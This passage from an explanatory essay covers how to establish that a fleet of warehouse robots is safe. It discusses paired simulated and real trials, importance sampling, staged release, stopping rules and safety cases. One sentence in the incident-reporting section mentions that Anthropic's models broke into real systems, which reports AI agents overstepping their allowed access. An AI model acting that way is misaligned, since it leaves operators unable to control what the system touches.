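If the simulator fails in the wrong runs, this estimate is therefore less precise than one that ignores the simulator. Running the simulator a million times instead of 10,000 would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is also unreliable with so few violations. If neither simulated violation coincides with a real one, the interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8 percent, although a rate cannot be negative. An exact method for 4 violations in 100 real trials gives 1.1 to 9.9 percent. The usual interval is least reliable when every pair agrees. If none of the 100 pairs had a violation in either setting, the second variance would be zero and the interval would be about 2 percent plus or minus 0.3, even though,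 by the clean-record bound, simulation and reality could still disagree in up to 3 percent of runs.

Real trials still take the most time and work. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* used 20 simulated runs but only 5 real ones for each combination of policy, task and type of change. A hundred paired hours in the warehouse would take just over four days of continuous running, plus the work of recording each starting condition and copying it into the simulator.

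### What SureSim saved

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this estimator in their SureSim method. They replace the usual interval with one that remains valid for small samples if scores have a known minimum and maximum. They tested the method on a single robot arm whose task was to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them in the right place. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for partial success.

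One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato. The other was π0, a general robot model with further training on seven objects. Each comparison used 60 pairs and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated trials.

| Policy and object positions | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of (real − simulated) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
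| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last case, π0 had an average real score of 0.98. The real scores hardly varied, and the simulator could not predict the little variation there was, so subtracting its scores only added noise. This case most resembles a compliance claim, because a fleet with violations in 1 percent of hours also has the same outcome in almost every hour. A simulator can help only if it predicts which few hours will have violations, so the savings of 20 to 25 percent may not carry over to rare violations.

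SureSim's guarantee also assumes that the paired and the extra simulated trials come from the same range of situations. Badithela and colleagues had real copies of about 120 objects and took the rest from public libraries of 3D models. With four positions, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the library objects, perhaps because the library objects were harder. The combined estimate was about 0.78, below the real-trial average of 0.83. In a warehouse, the estimate could easily be too high instead, if the extra simulated hours had lighter traffic than the real building.

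A related method, which uses the measured correlation to set how heavily it relies on the simulator, sometimes gave narrower intervals. But in tests on artificial data, those intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, particularly as the amount of simulated data grew.

### Finding rare failures and measuring how rare they are

Averaging over ordinary runs works badly when violations are very rare, even in simulation. One alternative is adversarial search, in which a program keeps changing the conditions until the system fails. It might find that two robots collide when people step out from both sides of an aisle just as a pallet falls. An engineer can then fix the fault, but the search does not show how often, if ever, the collision would happen in deployment. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) likewise distinguishes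 falsification, which looks for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure.

Importance sampling can recover a rate. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then gives each run a weight that undoes the change:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Vᵢ is 1 if run i contains a violation and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's conditions in normal operation, and Q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test.

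Suppose a person steps out in front of a robot in 1 of every 10,000 hours. A tester simulates 1,000 hours and makes this happen in 500 of them, and the robot hits the person in 50 of those. The tester weights each collision by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, the assumed real-world probability of a person stepping out divided by the simulated one, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one collision in 100,000 hours. Ordinary simulation would need about five million hours to measure that rate equally well. But if people step out ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate.

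The method can also miss kinds of failure the tester did not expect. Suppose the robots also hit someone in 1 of every 10,000 hours when nobody steps out, perhaps because a sensor freezes. The 500 ordinary hours in the test have only about a 5 percent chance of including such a collision. If they don't, the tester reports a rate about eleven times too low, and nothing in the data reveals the error. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness for language models, where importance sampling can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to balance making failures common against keeping the estimate stable, and tests it on events as rare as one in a billion in language models.

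In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed how much the approach can reduce testing. They trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to make dangerous moves at selected moments and drive normally otherwise. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 test episodes, some 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the normal rate of about 1.6 per 10 million episodes. Reaching a set precision took 91,000 episodes on average instead of 190 million. They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, and reached the same relative precision after 156 and 117 tests.

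When Feng and colleagues used a more obvious way of training the surrounding cars in that study, crashes became more frequent during training. This looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the real crash rate.

The 2026 Autoware study comes from some of the same researchers and uses a larger environment, with three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. Before testing the car, Liu and colleagues checked that their simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, and the rate in Michigan's records was 3.00. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reports a similar match at one real roundabout, including the types and severity of crashes. So a simulator of many interacting agents can reproduce a real violation rate when there are years of accident data to compare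 it with, but a new warehouse fleet has no such data. Matching the human crash rate also doesn't confirm the simulator's estimate for Autoware, and the later track tests were too limited to measure Autoware's crash rate.

Both driving studies test only one car, whereas aircraft collision avoidance comes closer to testing a team because both aircraft in an encounter may carry the system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews two such systems, the widely used TCAS and its successor ACAS X, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers built models of typical encounters from nine months of American radar data. They can use importance sampling to concentrate on the encounters most likely to end in a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. ACAS X uses a table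 computed in advance rather than a policy learned by trial and error, but its designers also started from a reward that penalises collisions.

Most of those encounters involve two aircraft, while ten robots may gather at a packing station. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex scenes because a few heavily weighted runs dominate the result, and many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. It is not known whether importance sampling would work for a fleet of twenty robots with learned policies.

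### Checks that researchers can make before release

These estimates are weak evidence if the tester chose the tasks or the measure after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish their tasks, metrics, number of runs and main comparison before they begin. If they compare two equally safe methods on ten independent tasks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false difference, they have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. With a fixed list, readers can see how many comparisons there were. Preregistration takes a few days of planning and gives researchers less freedom, although they can still report unplanned findings if they label them. Gorsane and colleagues' reanalysis of StarCraft maps showed how much the choice of tasks can matter in MARL. They recommend standard sets of tasks, but their data do not show how much preregistration would help.

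Testing policies with team sizes and partners that were absent from training also reveals whether they are safe only in the teams they trained with. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), simulated teams of five drones lost members during an episode. Policies trained with a fixed team succeeded much less often as losses became more likely, while policies trained with varying team sizes kept a high success rate. These success rates do not measure constraint violations.

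Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and their pilots followed its instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of a conflicting TCAS instruction. A claim based only on encounters between two cooperating systems would have overstated the protection. Testing a policy on held-out team sizes requires little more than simulation time if the policy can run in a team of any size. Testing it with held-out partners takes more work, because someone has to train or build them.

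An independent rerun can reveal that a gain came from particular code, settings or unfair tuning. It requires running the full training again, plus weeks of work by people who may get little credit for it. There is fairly good evidence that reruns matter. For example, when Shmueli and Shperberg reran published baselines, they got much lower rewards. Outside groups can also find faults in whole systems, as Liu and colleagues did at the roundabouts. Independent organisations often evaluate aircraft collision avoidance systems before the standards committees approve them.

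### Releasing a fleet in stages

A staged release starts where a failure would do little harm and expands only if the results are good enough. It can reveal errors in the simulator and conditions that nobody thought to model. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, went through several stages.

1. Its developers spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and changes to the design.
2. They flew 279 scripted encounters in controlled airspace. These flights exposed performance problems and provided data for correcting the simulation tools.
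3. Pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months. This showed that the alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft still needed changes.

Each kind of flight test revealed something that earlier work had missed. This is good evidence that testing in stages is useful, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the stages prevent. The worldwide rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, but air traffic control and pilot training also improved over that time.

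A warehouse operator might begin with dummies in place of staff, then run the fleet at night in an empty building, then open one area to trained staff. If the full fleet is twenty robots, all twenty should be running before any staff enter. Starting with five would be cheaper, but five robots form only 10 pairs, compared with 190 for twenty, so a month without violations would be little evidence of compliance in crowded aisles.

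### Monitoring with a rule for stopping

A fleet can become less safe after a successful release, as wheels wear down or orders increase. TCAS relied on assumptions about traffic density that suited the 1990s, and it gave more and more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew. Monitoring can detect such changes. A stopping rule sets in advance how many violations are too many, because an operator who decides this only afterwards will be tempted to keep the fleet running.

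Suppose the operator claims that the fleet has at most 1 contact per 1,000 hours, and would want to know soon if the real rate were 5. After k contacts in t hours, the operator calculates

L = 5ᵏ × e^(−0.004t)

L is the probability of that record at 5 contacts per 1,000 hours divided by its probability at 1 per 1,000. The operator stops the fleet when L reaches 20. If contacts occur independently and the claim is true, L has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks. The fleet stops if a second contact comes within the first 55 hours, a third within 458, or a fourth within 860.

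If the real rate is 5 contacts per 1,000 hours, the rule stops the fleet after 740 to 1,140 hours on average, or about four to six contacts. That may be tolerable for scraped bumpers. For injuries, the operator should stop the fleet after the first one and use near misses as an earlier warning. Aviation can use near misses this way partly because researchers have estimated that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision.

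Most of the running cost comes from sensors, staff time and deliveries lost to false alarms. Aviation has long used monitoring, which helped the developers of ACAS X reduce unwanted alerts. The numerical rule uses standard statistics, but applying it to robot fleets is only a recommendation.

Incident reporting extends monitoring to failures too rare for one operator to notice. If a fault injures someone once every ten years in each of 50 warehouses, most operators will think of their case as a freak accident, but a shared register would receive about five reports a year. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a record whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, and regulators, airlines and researchers analyse these records. Reporting would be riskier for warehouse companies, which could face bad publicity and lawsuits. Their reports would also need to include operating hours, so that analysts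 could compare incident rates between fleets. Anthropic built new simulated tests after its models broke into real systems, which is some evidence that incidents improve testing for language-model agents.

### A safety case for twenty robots

An operator who has all this evidence still has to show that together it supports the claim that the warehouse is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to write one. Whoever writes the safety case starts with a main claim, splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and records the context and assumptions.

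For the warehouse, the main claim might be that the twenty robots, running policies 3.2 and filter 1.4, are acceptably safe to operate among trained staff in this building. Five smaller claims could support it.

1. The operator has identified the ways in which the robots could hurt someone. The evidence is a review with floor staff, injury records from similar warehouses and the results of adversarial search.
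2. A robot can stop before it reaches a person. Engineers have measured braking distances with full loads, and delays in the sensors.
3. The robots keep clear of one another. The evidence is a proof that the filter works for any two robots, simulated hours corrected with paired trials, and separate tests of crowded packing stations, which the proof does not cover.
4. A robot that loses its sensors or radio stops without endangering anyone. Engineers have disconnected each of them during trials.
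5. The other four claims remain true. The operator repeats the relevant tests after every software change and follows the stopping rule.

A low benchmark cost does not establish any of these. It could help a little with the third if it meant the policies proposed fewer unsafe actions for the filter to correct.

The list of hazards is a likely weak point. In an example from *Formal Evidence Generation*, the claim that a control system is acceptably safe relies on the assumption "All hazards have been identified". An operator who assumed this could write a flawless argument and still overlook something like the gripper part missing from Luo and colleagues' simulator, so the sketch treats the completeness of the list as a claim that needs evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) adds that, for robots in nuclear facilities, the case must specify how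 the system handles failures without human help, which is why the sketch includes the fourth claim.

Safety cases take a lot of engineers' time and need a reviewer who is free to reject them. They are well established in some industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in Goal Structuring Notation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points to UL 4600, a standard with criteria for judging whether a safety case for a self-driving vehicle or similar system is acceptable. Wide use shows that companies can produce safety cases, but it is weaker evidence that the documents prevent accidents.

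### Would such standards stop research?

A student with a new algorithm doesn't have a warehouse, a fleet or 18 weeks to spare. If every safe MARL paper needed a safety case, only large companies could publish, and good ideas would take much longer to appear.

Papers about algorithms don't have to make claims about deployed systems. Such a paper might claim that training with method A produced lower simulated costs than training with method B on eight named tasks, with equal tuning. Supporting that claim requires enough training runs, a fixed list of tasks and code that others can rerun, but no trials on real robots. A claim about a deployed system concerns one version of one fleet in one place, and it requires real trials even if the algorithm is old or simple. A good training method can still produce an unsafe fleet, and a good filter and brakes may make a fleet safe even if its training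 method is mediocre.

Small hardware experiments also fit this scheme if their conclusions are equally limited. In the Def-MARL experiment, three real drones flew through a corridor 16 times without a violation, which supports a violation rate below about 17 percent for that policy in that corridor. The result is worth publishing, but an operator could not rely on it to let people walk among the drones.

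Even the standards for algorithms would burden some groups, because ten training runs cost more than three. A group that can afford only three can still publish if it presents the result as preliminary and leaves the firmer claim to whoever repeats the work. The company that wants to run a deployed system should pay the much larger cost of testing it, since it already has the robots and the building.
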